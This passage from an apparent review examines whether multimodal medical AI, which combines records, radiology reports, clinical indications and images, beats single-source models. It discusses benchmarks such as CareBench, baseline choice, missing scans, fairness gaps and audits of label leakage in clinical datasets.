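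Agreement between radiologists is a poor guide to whether a history has helped. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography* (2025), readers assessed radiographs of the joints between the spine and pelvis in patients with an inflammatory spinal disease. Their agreement on the right joint rose from 0.53 to 0.77 once they knew the diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper warns that this knowledge may have anchored them. Two readers who lean towards the same known diagnosis will agree more often, whether or not they assess the joint more accurately.

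### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

A clinical history can raise sensitivity in two ways. It can improve discrimination, by helping the radiologist tell diseased patients from healthy ones, or it can lower the radiologist's threshold, making them more willing to call any faint shadow a disease.

Suppose a radiologist reads chest X-rays from 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 healthy patients, without any clinical history. The radiologist sees clear signs of pneumonia in 40 of the ill patients, possible signs in 30 and none in 30. Among the healthy patients, the numbers are 5, 20 and 75. If the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia only when the signs are clear, sensitivity is 40% and specificity is 95%.

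Now every request carries the note "cough, possible pneumonia", and the radiologist starts to count possible signs as well. Sensitivity rises to 70%, but specificity falls to 75%. The AUROC is unchanged because the radiologist ranks the X-rays exactly as before.

In a different case, the history helps the radiologist to interpret the shadows on the scan. The radiologist now sees clear signs of disease in 60 of the 100 ill patients, possible signs in 20 and none in 20. Among the 100 healthy patients, the radiologist sees clear signs in 5, possible signs in 10 and none in 85. The radiologist still calls a scan positive only when the signs are clear.

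| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Accuracy if 50% are ill | Accuracy if 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 40% | 95% | 0.76 | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| History lowers the threshold | 70% | 75% | 0.76 | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| History improves discrimination | 60% | 95% | 0.85 | 77.5% | 91.5% |

The last two columns show why overall accuracy can mislead. Reader experiments often include a much higher proportion of patients with disease than a hospital sees, because researchers need enough positive cases. In such a sample, a lower threshold appears to improve accuracy. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, the same change would raise false alarms from 45 to 225 per 1,000 patients.

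Some published gains from adding the clinical history are hard to interpret because most or all of the patients had tumours. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (2022), three readers' accuracy at detecting primary tumours rose from 77% to 87% with the history. But 64 of the 84 patients had cancer, so a reader who reported a tumour on every scan would have scored 76%. *The Role of 18F-Fluorodeoxyglucose (18F-FDG) Positron Emission Tomography/Computed Tomography (PET/CT) Values* (2026) is even harder to interpret. Before the second reading, the researchers told the radiologists that every patient had at least one bladder tumour and also let them adjust the display, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. The study also could not measure specificity, because it included no tumour-free patients.

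The tuberculosis result is more convincing, because a change of threshold alone cannot raise both sensitivity and specificity. Two of the three readers improved on both. The third made fewer positive calls, with sensitivity falling from 57% to 50% and specificity rising from 76% to 94%. When the two measures move in opposite directions, researchers need the whole ROC curve, which requires readers to rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no.

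### How much of the gain an AI system could use

A shift of threshold is useful if it differs between patients for good reason. A radiologist who calls pneumonia more readily in patients with a fever than in those without will rank the whole group better, even if the history doesn't help them see anything new in any single image. Yapp and colleagues think this is a likely explanation for the benefit of history, which they see as setting the probability of disease before the scan. If they are right, an AI system could get the same benefit by combining the temperature in the record with a report written by a radiologist who hadn't seen that temperature.

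An experiment from 1994 suggests that some of the benefit arises earlier, while the radiologist is looking at the image. Nine readers interpreted 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their AUROC was 0.675 without a history, 0.693 when they received the history after viewing the image (not a significant difference), and 0.745 when they received it before viewing. Readers may have used the history to search for abnormalities that they would otherwise have missed. Alternatively, they may be reluctant to revise an opinion once they have formed it.

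*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) proposes a fairer comparison than the usual one between readings with and without history. Researchers would combine the prior information with both the blind reading and the informed reading, then compare the accuracy of the two combinations. The paper tested this on women with breast symptoms, using an earlier mammogram in place of a history. The AUROC of ultrasound was 4.6% higher when readers could see the mammogram. The difference was much smaller once both sides of the comparison included the mammogram's result, because most of the apparent gain had come from information that the doctors already had.

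The experiments with radiologists are seriously limited as evidence of how much the clinical history would help a system that reads finished reports, because those reports may already reflect the indication. Laboratory results and older notes that the radiologist did not see are therefore more likely to help.

The experiments show that the history contains information an image-reading system could use, at least for some diseases, but they cannot show that a particular model will use it well. A model may learn to repeat the diagnosis suggested in the indication and make little use of the image, and a false history can mislead language models as it can radiologists.

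*CheXthought* suggests that this danger may be greatest for conditions that the indication often names or strongly implies. Its readers mentioned the clinical context in 55% of the readings where it was available. Those who did were more accurate on three such conditions, by 16 percentage points for a collapsed lung, 6 for an enlarged heart and 4 for a shadow in the lung. The readers chose whether to mention the context, so the comparison is not an experiment. Among readers of the same image, the overall difference was only about 0.03 standard deviations.

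Most of the experiments gave radiologists a few relevant lines of history. A model that receives the whole electronic health record has to find the relevant information among years of notes, many copied from earlier notes and some wrong.

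## Retrospective experiments: does combining sources beat the best single source?

Most evidence about combined models comes from retrospective experiments. Researchers take data on past patients whose diagnoses are known, train one model on several sources and other models on one source each, and compare the models on patients held back from training.

Models that combine sources usually outperform those that use a single source. *Is Multimodal Better?*, a systematic review by Benani and colleagues of research up to January 2025, found that they did so in 91% of 97 studies. In intensive care, *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the same in 69 of 73 comparisons.

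The gains are modest. In the intensive care studies, AUROC rose by an average of 4.4%, which would take a model from 0.80 to about 0.835. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024), a review of 432 papers, sampled 48 that clearly described a comparison and found an average gain of 6.2 percentage points.

Few of these studies test radiology reports. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, audited 177 comparisons and found that fewer than one in ten used free text of any kind, while more than 85% used images. Text is more common in intensive care research, where 54 of the 86 studies in the review used it, but that count combines clinical notes and imaging reports.

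### Why the tally of wins is weak evidence

Teams have less reason to publish a combined model that fails, and journals have less reason to accept the paper. *Is Multimodal Better?* warns of this publication bias and rates 41% of the studies it reviewed as having a high risk of bias in their methods. Of the papers reviewed in *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine*, 72% reported an improvement, only 5% reported no notable improvement, and 22% never compared the combined model with a single source. The papers that made this comparison rarely tested whether the difference could be due to chance. An older review by Mohsen and colleagues also concluded that combined models do better, but it did not assess the quality of its 34 studies.

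Feng's audit is mainly about the choice of baseline. A model that combines a CT scan, laboratory results and the patient's history needs to be compared with three single-source models, one for each source. If researchers build only the image model, they can't tell whether the combination beats a model that uses laboratory results alone. Among the studies that reported AUROCs, those with a separate model for every source had an average gain of 0.046, and the rest had an average gain of 0.080.

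Those two groups of studies may differ in other ways, so Feng also compared results within studies. For 78 studies with a full set of baselines, Feng calculated what the gain would have been if the researchers had not built the model for the strongest source. The average gain rose from 0.046 to 0.108. Researchers can easily omit the strongest source because it is often not the scan. Structured clinical data were the best single source, or tied for best, in 27 of the 60 studies that had a model for them. Yet full sets of baselines are becoming less common, appearing in 69% of the studies from the Benani review but in an estimated 46% of those published since.

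A stronger baseline also leaves less room for improvement. The median AUROC gain was 0.127 when the single-source model scored 0.70 or less, and 0.023 when it scored above 0.90. The largest gain in the audit, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image model scored 0.26, far worse than guessing.

Most test sets were small, with a median of about 217 patients in the older studies and 150 in the newer ones. Feng found smaller gains in larger test sets, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once studies from a second database were added, and *Is Multimodal Better?* found no link between dataset size and gain. Tests at other hospitals were uncommon. Only 28% of Feng's older studies and an estimated 21% of the newer ones tested both models on outside data, and only 8 of the 86 intensive care studies included any external test. When studies did test the gain elsewhere,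 it was no smaller on average, which is some evidence that the gains aren't specific to one hospital.

### CareBench: 14 ways of joining a record to a chest X-ray

A benchmark avoids some of these problems by running many methods on the same patients and reporting failures as well as successes. *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called CareBench, built from MIMIC data. It combines structured records with X-ray images but uses no report text.

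Yin and colleagues started with 73,181 intensive care stays. They kept only the first stay of each emergency or other unplanned admission that lasted at least 48 hours, which left 26,947. Of these, 7,149 had a chest X-ray taken between 24 hours before and 48 hours after admission to intensive care. The models used data from the first 48 hours to identify which of 25 conditions the patient had. The correct answers came from diagnosis codes, which cover long-standing conditions such as diabetes as well as new ones such as pneumonia.

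The comparison included two models that used only the record, one that used only the X-ray, and 14 fusion methods. On the 7,149 stays with both sources, the best fusion method, InfoReg, had an average AUPRC of 0.495, compared with 0.472 for the best record model, a transformer, and 0.400 for the X-ray model.

That gain of 0.023 is the most favourable figure because it compares the best of 14 fusion methods with the best of three baselines. The median fusion method scored about 0.483, a gain of 0.011, and three of the 14 did worse than the record alone. Yin and colleagues also used repeated trials to tune settings specific to eight of the fusion methods, including InfoReg, while the single-source models had no such settings to tune. Some of the 0.023 may therefore reflect selection and tuning.

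The average hides large differences between conditions.

| Condition (AUPRC) | Best record model | X-ray alone | InfoReg | Best of 14 fusion methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.310 | 0.378 | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| Pneumonia | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
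| Sepsis | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.574 | 0.576 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.601 | 0.215 | 0.586 | 0.608 |

Combining the record and the X-ray clearly improves the diagnosis of heart failure. The two are about equally informative alone, and they contain different evidence, such as oxygen needs in the record and heart size on the X-ray. The gain is small for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that has no typical appearance on a chest X-ray. For diabetes with complications, the X-ray is nearly useless, and combining the two with InfoReg did worse than the record alone, as the theory that extra inputs can add noise would predict.

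The gain for conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical system, probably came from the image model detecting pacemakers, since an X-ray can show a pacemaker but not electrical signals. If so, the model was identifying patients whose condition had already been diagnosed and treated. The gain counts on the benchmark but would be of little use to a clinician.

Yin and colleagues attribute much of the record's strength to its vital signs and laboratory results, but their list of inputs supports only the part about vital signs. The inputs include heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen levels, urine output and scores for consciousness, but the only blood test is glucose, with no white cell count or BNP. CareBench therefore tests combining X-rays with bedside monitoring. A record with full laboratory results could make the X-ray either less necessary or easier to interpret.

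The benchmark also included predicting death in hospital. The best AUPRC rose from 0.451 with the record alone to 0.481 with both sources, but the gains for this task were often not statistically significant. Simple fusion scored 0.433, below the record alone.

### Whether the fusion method matters

For the 25 conditions, methods that let the sources interact do only slightly better than simple late fusion, although Yin and colleagues call the advantage substantial. Their late-fusion model scored 0.489, against 0.495 for InfoReg, and matched InfoReg on pneumonia, the condition they use to illustrate the advantage of interaction. Their late-fusion model is also closer to joint fusion, because they train the parts for the two sources together, so CareBench doesn't test late fusion in the usual sense, with separately trained models.

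Their other explanation for the differences is that the record dominates training. The record contains hourly measurements over two days, while the X-ray is a single image. Two of the 14 methods counteract this imbalance directly. InfoReg slows learning from the richer source early in training, and AUG repeatedly gives the weaker source extra training. These two methods had the best average ranks across the 25 conditions, 4.6 and 4.8, although they combine the sources in a fairly simple way.

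These results fit the theory of competition between sources, but they don't establish it as the cause. DrFuse, which separates what the two sources share from what is unique to each, scored 0.493 without such balancing. Its score differs from InfoReg's by no more than the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

### When the scan is missing

About three quarters of the stays in CareBench have no chest X-ray. When Yin and colleagues ran all the methods on the full set of 26,947 stays, the best fusion methods scored 0.488, compared with 0.479 for the record alone, so the gain fell from 0.023 to 0.009. Six of the 14 methods did worse than the record alone.

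Much of this fall is to be expected, because only 27% of patients have an X-ray. If an X-ray adds 0.023 for them and nothing for the others, the average gain is about 0.006. This estimate is rough, because AUPRCs don't average exactly this way and the two groups of patients differ, but it suggests that the best methods kept most of the X-ray's value for the patients who had one. Across all its patients, a hospital should still expect a gain from fusion closer to 0.009 than to 0.023.

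Yin and colleagues then varied the share of missing X-rays from 0% to 80%. They filled the gap with zeros for methods that can't handle a missing image. All the leading methods lost accuracy as more images were missing, but InfoReg and AUG lost it more slowly than DrFuse and M3Care, two methods designed for missing sources. The network has even less opportunity to learn from images when most training examples have no X-ray, and balancing the sources appears to help it learn from the few it has.

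This finding is hard to reconcile with another of the benchmark's conclusions, that incomplete data require specially designed models. On the full set of stays, two such models, MedFuse and HEALNet, scored 0.469 and 0.475 for the 25 conditions, below the score for the record alone. InfoReg, which has no special design for missing images, tied for first place. However, MedFuse tied for the highest AUROC for predicting death, so the best choice may depend on the task.

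Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda (2026), in *Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness*, tried a design that combines both ideas. Their model uses chest X-ray images and structured records from MIMIC to detect 14 findings. When a source is missing, a mask removes it from the calculation instead of filling the gap with invented values, so the missing source affects neither the prediction nor the training of its own part of the network. Training also hides one of the available sources at random, so that the model has to learn to use each one alone.

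Caruso and colleagues tested their model in two situations. In the first, sources were missing from the training data, so the model had fewer patients with complete data from which to learn how the sources relate. In the second, sources were missing only at prediction time, as when a scan is delayed. In both, they removed more and more of one source until only the other remained, and their model lost accuracy more gradually than the methods they compared it with.

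Only 12 of the 177 studies in Feng's audit tested the trained model with an entire source absent. Artificial deletion also differs from what happens in hospitals, where X-rays and blood tests are not missing at random. A model may learn to use their absence as a clue.

### Fairness between groups of patients

Higher average accuracy can come with wider differences between groups. Yin and colleagues compared racial groups among the 7,149 patients with both sources. For each model, they measured the gap between the best and worst group results.

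Every fusion method had a larger gap in AUPRC than the record-only transformer. Several of the more accurate methods, including InfoReg and DrFuse, also had larger gaps in sensitivity, false alarms and calibration. For nearly all the models, gaps in sensitivity were wider than gaps in false alarms, so the main inequality was in missed disease.

AUPRC depends on how common a condition is, so some gap between groups would exist even if a model worked equally well for everyone. But all the models used data from the same patients, so differences in how common conditions were can't easily explain why the gap widened when the X-ray was added. The image model may be less accurate for some groups, or small groups may offer too few examples of how the two sources relate. The benchmark doesn't separate these causes, and it comes from one hospital. Still, it shows that developers can't assume a second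 source will compensate for bias in the first.

### When the radiology report is one of the sources

In HAIM (2022), the best-known early experiment with text, Soenksen and colleagues trained 14,324 models on MIMIC data, covering every combination of tables, measurements over time, text and images. They reported that combined models beat single-source ones by 6% to 33%. But ten of the 12 tasks were chest diagnoses that software had extracted from radiology reports, so the same reports could not be a fair input for predicting them. The range is therefore a poor guide to how much a report adds to a record.

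Other studies add text last and measure the improvement. *Multimodal AI-driven Biomarker for Early Detection of Cancer Cachexia* describes a model for cachexia, the severe loss of weight and muscle that accompanies some cancers. Its accuracy was 77% with clinical variables, 81% after adding laboratory data, and 85% after also adding symptoms extracted from clinical notes. The four-point gain from the notes could have been larger if the researchers had added them first, because notes often mention laboratory results. Adding sources in this order also doesn't compare the combination with the notes alone.

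Yang, Li and Cao (2026) make a more complete comparison in *LUNG-KGMM*, testing the record, the report and the X-ray image both alone and together. Their model estimates a patient's chance of developing lung cancer within one to six years, so it predicts future disease rather than diagnosing present disease. They trained and tested it separately on 20,626 samples from MIMIC and 127,912 from a health data platform in the Chinese city of Xiamen. Before training, they removed words naming cancer or its treatment from the reports, but kept follow-up recommendations and findings such as nodules.

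| Input | MIMIC AUROC | MIMIC AUPRC | Xiamen AUROC | Xiamen AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0.743 | 0.163 | 0.873 | 0.528 |
| Report | 0.873 | 0.432 | 0.870 | 0.543 |
| Record and report | 0.845 | 0.391 | 0.912 | 0.672 |
| Record, report and X-ray image | 0.860 | 0.484 | no images | no images |
| All available sources and guideline terms | 0.885 | 0.507 | 0.919 | 0.683 |

In the MIMIC data, combining the report with the record gave an AUROC 0.028 lower than the report alone. A study that used only the record as its baseline would have reported a gain of 0.102. Adding the X-ray image recovered part of the 0.028 deficit. With all three sources, the AUROC was still lower than with the report alone, but the AUPRC was higher, so whether fusion helped depends on the measure.

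The full model does beat the report on both measures, by 0.012 in AUROC. But it also uses terms from clinical guidelines, which software adds when the report mentions certain findings. For a nodule, for example, the software adds terms stating that size and density matter. These terms contain no new information about the patient, but they make the report easier for a small network to use. Measuring how much the record and image contribute would require comparing the full model with one given only the report and guideline terms, and the published comparisons don't include that test.

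A difference of 0.012 is also hard to distinguish from chance. The published sensitivities imply that only about 55 patients in the MIMIC test set developed cancer within a year. Removing the explicit cancer words from the reports raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.873. An ideal reader can't do better with less information, so this rise gives a rough idea of the size of the noise. The shortfall of 0.028 for the record and report together may also be partly noise.

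The Xiamen data show the clearest gain from report text among these studies. The record and the report performed equally well alone, and combining them raised the AUROC by 0.039 and the AUPRC by 0.129 over the best single source. The Xiamen training set was six times as large as the one in MIMIC, which gave the model more chance to learn how the sources relate, and the Xiamen record was much more informative. The study doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

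The trained models did not transfer well between the two datasets. A model trained on MIMIC scored 0.750 in Xiamen, and one trained in Xiamen scored 0.706 on MIMIC. Both used the record, the report and the guideline terms, yet did worse than a model trained locally on the record alone. The two sets of reports are in different languages, which makes this an unusually hard test, but hospitals that share a language also differ in how radiologists write and how staff fill in records.

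### Checking when each entry reached the record

Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, was an early test case for combining scans with patient records. In 2020, Huang and colleagues at Stanford combined CT images with electronic health records. Their best model used late fusion and had an AUROC of 0.947, higher than models using either source alone. Two public datasets followed, RadFusion in 2021 and INSPECT in 2023. Both pair CT scans with records, and INSPECT also includes report text. Yin and colleagues point out that the experiments published with both datasets used only late fusion.

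The value of such a result depends on when each item entered the record. Doctors often order a D-dimer, a blood test for signs of clotting, to decide whether a patient needs the scan, so its result is usually a fair input. A code for an embolism two years ago is also fair because it is part of the patient's history, but a code from the current stay is not, since coders assign it after the diagnosis. Blood thinners are harder to classify because a doctor may start them before the scan on strong suspicion of a clot, or after the report confirms one. If the database stores only the date of the order, researchers can't tell which happened, and the safest choice is to leave out everything from the day of the scan.

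Whether report text leaks the answer also depends on what is being predicted. A report that describes a clot reveals the answer if the task is to diagnose the embolism, but it is a legitimate input for predicting whether the patient will die in the following months. INSPECT covers both kinds of task, so results that use its report text have to be interpreted according to the task.

Timing also affects how to interpret results from newer, much larger models. Oncoformer, published in July 2026, combines patients' long-term records with chest X-ray images and draws on 17.7 million clinical visits. Its developers tested it on outside groups of patients, including the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. It had an AUROC of 0.956 for diagnosing cancer of any type and 0.869 for predicting cancer up to a year before diagnosis. Some drop is expected because tumours are harder to detect at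 an earlier stage, but a record made close to diagnosis may also contain referrals, scans and blood tests that a doctor ordered because of suspected cancer. The earlier prediction is therefore more useful to a clinic. Both figures are for the combined model, and measuring what the X-ray adds requires a comparison with the record alone.

### What stored records cannot show

The reference diagnoses in a retrospective study usually come from clinicians who had all the sources. If a doctor diagnosed heart failure from an X-ray and a blood test, and a coder recorded it, a model with both sources is better placed to match that diagnosis than a model with one, even when the doctor was wrong. The experiments with radiologists had the same problem when the experts who set the reference diagnoses had read the patient's history. A diagnosis that everyone missed is also absent from the codes, so a model's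 correct detection of it counts as a false positive.

Stored data also lack the results of tests that nobody ordered. CareBench therefore can't measure what an X-ray would have added in the 19,798 stays without one, which a hospital needs to know before it orders more scans for a model. Only three of the 177 studies in Feng's audit quantified the cost or burden of obtaining the extra source.

These experiments usually compare a combined model with another model, but in a hospital the alternative is a doctor who already combines the sources. The intensive care review by Yang and colleagues found only five studies that compared combined models with clinicians. The models had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.84, and the clinicians 0.79 to 0.82. Even if a model beat clinicians in a fair comparison, that would not show whether doctors make better decisions when they see its output.

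None of the 177 studies in Feng's audit made its predictions before the outcomes were known. Sixteen had recruited their patients prospectively, but the researchers ran the models afterwards. Most of the papers still claimed that their model could be clinically useful, and an estimated 14% of the recent ones stated that it would improve care. Both claims depend on what happens when doctors use the model, which archived records don't show. A model might have flagged the invented patient's pneumonia at 15:30, 50 minutes before the radiologist dictated the report, but her record doesn't show whether the doctor would have trusted the warning, started the antibiotic sooner or waited for the radiologist anyway.

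## Audits for leakage: when the combined record already contains the answer

The invented patient's stored record includes her radiology report, antibiotic order and discharge codes. None of these existed at 15:30, when the model is supposed to diagnose her, but a careless researcher can include them all in its input.

Leakage happens in five main ways. The radiology report can state the label, the answer the model has to predict. The model's input can include notes or codes recorded after the time of the prediction. Treatments can reveal what the doctor suspected. The same patient can appear in both the training and the test data. The existence of a scan can itself signal illness, although using that clue is sometimes fair.

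### When the report states the answer

Report-label circularity is a particular risk with chest X-rays, because researchers usually use software to extract the labels from the findings and impression sections of the report. A model that reads the same text can match those labels just by imitating the software.

Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, measured how much this leakage inflates a score. They split 15,000 chest X-ray examinations from a public collection, each with two images, into 12,253 for training, 1,398 for validation and 1,349 for testing. The program CheXbert extracted five observations from the findings and impression: collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung tissue, fluid around the lungs, and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). An observation counted as present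 if the report affirmed it or mentioned it tentatively, and as absent if the report denied it or left it out.

Shahid and Iqbal then trained models on different inputs. The scores are averages over the five observations.

| Input | Exists before the report? | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Yes | 0.643 | 0.117 |
| Two images | Yes | 0.694 | 0.131 |
| Indication | Yes | 0.749 | 0.223 |
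| Two images and indication | Yes | 0.780 | 0.231 |
| Findings and impression | No | 0.979 | 0.836 |
| Findings and impression, names of the five observations removed | No | 0.974 | 0.784 |
| Findings and impression, synonyms and descriptive phrases also removed | No | 0.973 | 0.749 |
| Two images with findings and impression | No | 0.953 | 0.699 |

The 0.979 measures how well the model imitates CheXbert, not how well it diagnoses. CheXbert computed every label from the report text, so a perfect imitator would score 1. Adding the images to the report lowered the score to 0.953. But a study that compared only the images (0.694) with the images and report together would have reported a large gain from fusion.

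Removing the disease names barely reduced the leakage, because the rest of the report still describes the disease. A radiologist who sees fluid around a lung may also write where it is, how much there is, whether it has grown since the last scan and how doctors have treated it. Shahid and Iqbal did not identify which phrases revealed the answers, and they note that a more thorough mask might remove more.

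A report can still reveal the answer after its diagnostic words are masked. Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026) combined chest X-ray images with the findings section in *CheXFuse* to separate normal from abnormal examinations. They masked diagnostic words, denials such as "no pneumothorax", and phrases strongly associated with either label in the training data. In one masked example, a normal report is reduced to short sentences about the lungs, heart and skeleton, with every verdict blanked out. A reader can still guess that it is normal, because a radiologist who finds disease usually has more to describe. The text model's accuracy was 95.3% before masking and 94.9% after, compared with 70.5% for the image alone.

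The combined model reached 95.7% with the original reports, which was not significantly better than the text alone on 211 test cases. It relied heavily on the text. With masked reports, the image model and the text model gave opposite answers on 38 cases in all three training runs. The combined model gave the text model's answer in all 38, including the one where the image model was right. Raju and colleagues present the work as a test of fusion methods, not of screening before a report exists.

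Stricter masking removes useful information. In their lung cancer study, Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not remove all signs of a radiologist's concern from the reports without also deleting legitimate findings, such as nodules, which are the reason to read the reports.

### Why the indication's score is not proof of better diagnosis

The indication is a fair input for a model that runs before the report exists, and it rarely names the target condition. Shahid and Iqbal found only seven direct mentions of a target condition in the test indications, and masking them changed the AUROC by about 0.001. The indication had a higher AUROC than the images (0.749 versus 0.694), but this is weak evidence that it improves diagnosis.

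The image model was a weak baseline. Its main network had been trained on everyday photographs, and Shahid and Iqbal did not adapt it to X-rays. The indication might add less to a better image model.

The labels may also favour models that read the indication, because the reason for a scan can influence what radiologists mention. Suppose 1,000 patients have an indication of heart failure and another 1,000 have an indication of cough, and 100 in each group have a small amount of fluid around the lungs. Radiologists mention the fluid in 80 of the heart failure cases but only 50 of the cough cases, because they look harder for it when they expect it. Of the 130 patients labelled positive, 62% have the heart failure indication, compared with 49% of those labelled negative. A model that reads only the indication would have an AUROC of 0.56 on these labels, even though fluid is equally common in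 both groups.

Some indications also include an earlier diagnosis, which is real information but already known to the doctor who wrote the request. Shahid and Iqbal point out that a patient who comes for follow-up of heart failure is likely to have fluid in or around the lungs, even if the request doesn't mention fluid.

The indication was the best single-source baseline, ahead of the images. Adding both images to it raised the AUROC by 0.031 and the AUPRC by 0.008. The 95% confidence intervals for the two AUROCs overlap (0.716 to 0.780 for the indication, 0.749 to 0.811 for the combination), and Shahid and Iqbal did not report a direct test of the difference. Counting tentative mentions as absent gave similar AUROCs, so the pattern does not depend on how they treated hedged wording.

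### Later notes and codes in early predictions

Diagnosis codes commonly leak information from the end of a hospital stay into predictions about its beginning. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three kinds of model on MIMIC data to predict death in hospital using only the codes from the same stay, without vital signs, laboratory results, notes or scans. The models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used much of the rest of the record.

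The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies several days later. On the first day, a doctor would know only about the pain, but the final codes used to train a model would also include the septic shock and cardiac arrest.

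Some leaks were harder to spot. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians are more likely to document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

They also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC. Of these, 92 predicted an event within the same stay, and 37 of those 92 used that stay's codes as inputs, despite an explicit warning in the MIMIC documentation. The review covers only MIMIC, and many of the studies predicted events such as death rather than a diagnosis. But the leak is even more direct when a diagnostic model uses the codes, because one of them may be the diagnosis itself.

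Hospitals mark some codes as "present on admission", but this doesn't rule out leakage. Coders add the mark after they have assigned the codes, so it doesn't show what anyone knew on the first day. Codes from earlier stays are usually safe.

A single number can also leak the outcome. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) audited their earlier model, which predicted death after 48 hours in intensive care. They had restricted vital signs and laboratory results to those 48 hours, but the model also used the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. Longer stays were associated with death, so this input helped the model predict it.

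The way researchers select data can also leak the answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common design for predicting sepsis, in which researchers use the record from admission until onset for patients who develop sepsis and the whole stay for everyone else. Events that typically happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records of patients without sepsis and reveal the label.

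Free text is the hardest part of the record to clear of leaked answers. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) explains that progress notes often contain discharge plans before the formal discharge. Filtering by time keeps those notes because they were written before the discharge, and deleting the word "discharge" leaves indirect signs of the plan. The same problem arises in diagnosis when a doctor writes down a plan to treat pneumonia before the radiologist has reported.

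### Treatments that reveal what the doctor suspected

A model published in 2018 predicted who would develop high blood pressure within the next year, with an AUROC of 0.870. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, found that five of the model's six most important predictors were common blood pressure drugs. They argue that the model may have been identifying people who already had high blood pressure but whose records lacked the diagnosis, which a doctor could do by looking at their prescriptions. The model's developers reported that it was already in use in the US state of Maine, according to UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage*.

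Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues measured a similar effect in patients with COVID-19. A model that predicted admission to intensive care had an AUROC of 0.76 when its inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after admission to the unit. Without that input, the AUROC was 0.64, and the positive predictive value fell from 49% to 17%.

For the invented patient, the antibiotic order at 16:35 has the same role. CareBench removed treatment variables from its records, which prevents this leakage but also discards useful history. Last year's chemotherapy, for example, is a good reason to suspect an infection today.

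### One patient in both the training and the test data

The invented patient was also admitted last year. Suppose a researcher splits the X-rays at random, and last year's film goes into the training set with the label "heart failure" while this year's goes into the test set. A model could recognise her from the shape of her ribs or an implanted device and repeat last year's label. Combining sources makes her easier to recognise, because her long-term diagnoses, medicines and copied notes are also nearly the same in both years.

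Repeat patients are common in hospital data. Ramadan and colleagues' dataset had 422,534 admissions from 180,640 patients. If X-rays are split at random, with three-quarters used for training and the rest for testing, and a test film comes from a patient with three films, there is a 94% chance (1 − 0.25²) that at least one of the other two is in the training set.

### When the existence of a scan is a clue

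The existence of a scan or note, like an order for a blood test, can signal a doctor's concern before a model reads the contents. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, EMNLP, 2025) studied 20,000 adults in MIMIC who had been in intensive care. All had structured data, 85% had radiology reports, 75.5% had discharge summaries and 26.1% had chest X-rays. Patients with all four sources were more likely to return to hospital within 30 days and to need intensive care within 90 days of discharge.

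Liang and colleagues' model takes the pattern of available sources as an input, encoded as four ones and zeros, and uses it to weight each source. Adding this component to a basic fusion model raised the AUROC for readmission from 0.717 to 0.793, though the component also changed how the model combined the sources. A final step corrects the prediction for each pattern. In the paper's example, the model had underestimated readmission among patients without notes, so this step raises one such patient's predicted risk from 30% to 38%.

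The evidence that the availability of data sources predicts outcomes is convincing, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The full model's headline AUROCs, 0.8657 for readmission and 0.9824 for intensive care, are identical to those for the 931 patients who had all four sources. For patients with only structured data, the AUROC for readmission was 0.723.

Another of the paper's tasks was to predict death in hospital, using inputs that included discharge summaries. Liang and colleagues give no cut-off time for these summaries in their description of how they prepared the text. A discharge summary is a fair input for predicting readmission, but for a patient who died in hospital it would normally record the death.

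Hospital activity can be informative in much larger datasets too. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their results came close to those published for models that used the full record.

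### The hip fracture study

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues showed in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) that an image model can pick up the same clues from the pixels. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in New York. Software that read the radiologists' notes identified fractures in about 3% of the X-rays. They combined the images with two sets of data, neither of which included the report's conclusions. Patient data consisted of age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. Hospital-process data included the scanner, department, time of the scan and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

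| Input | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient data | 0.79 |
| Hospital-process data | 0.89 |
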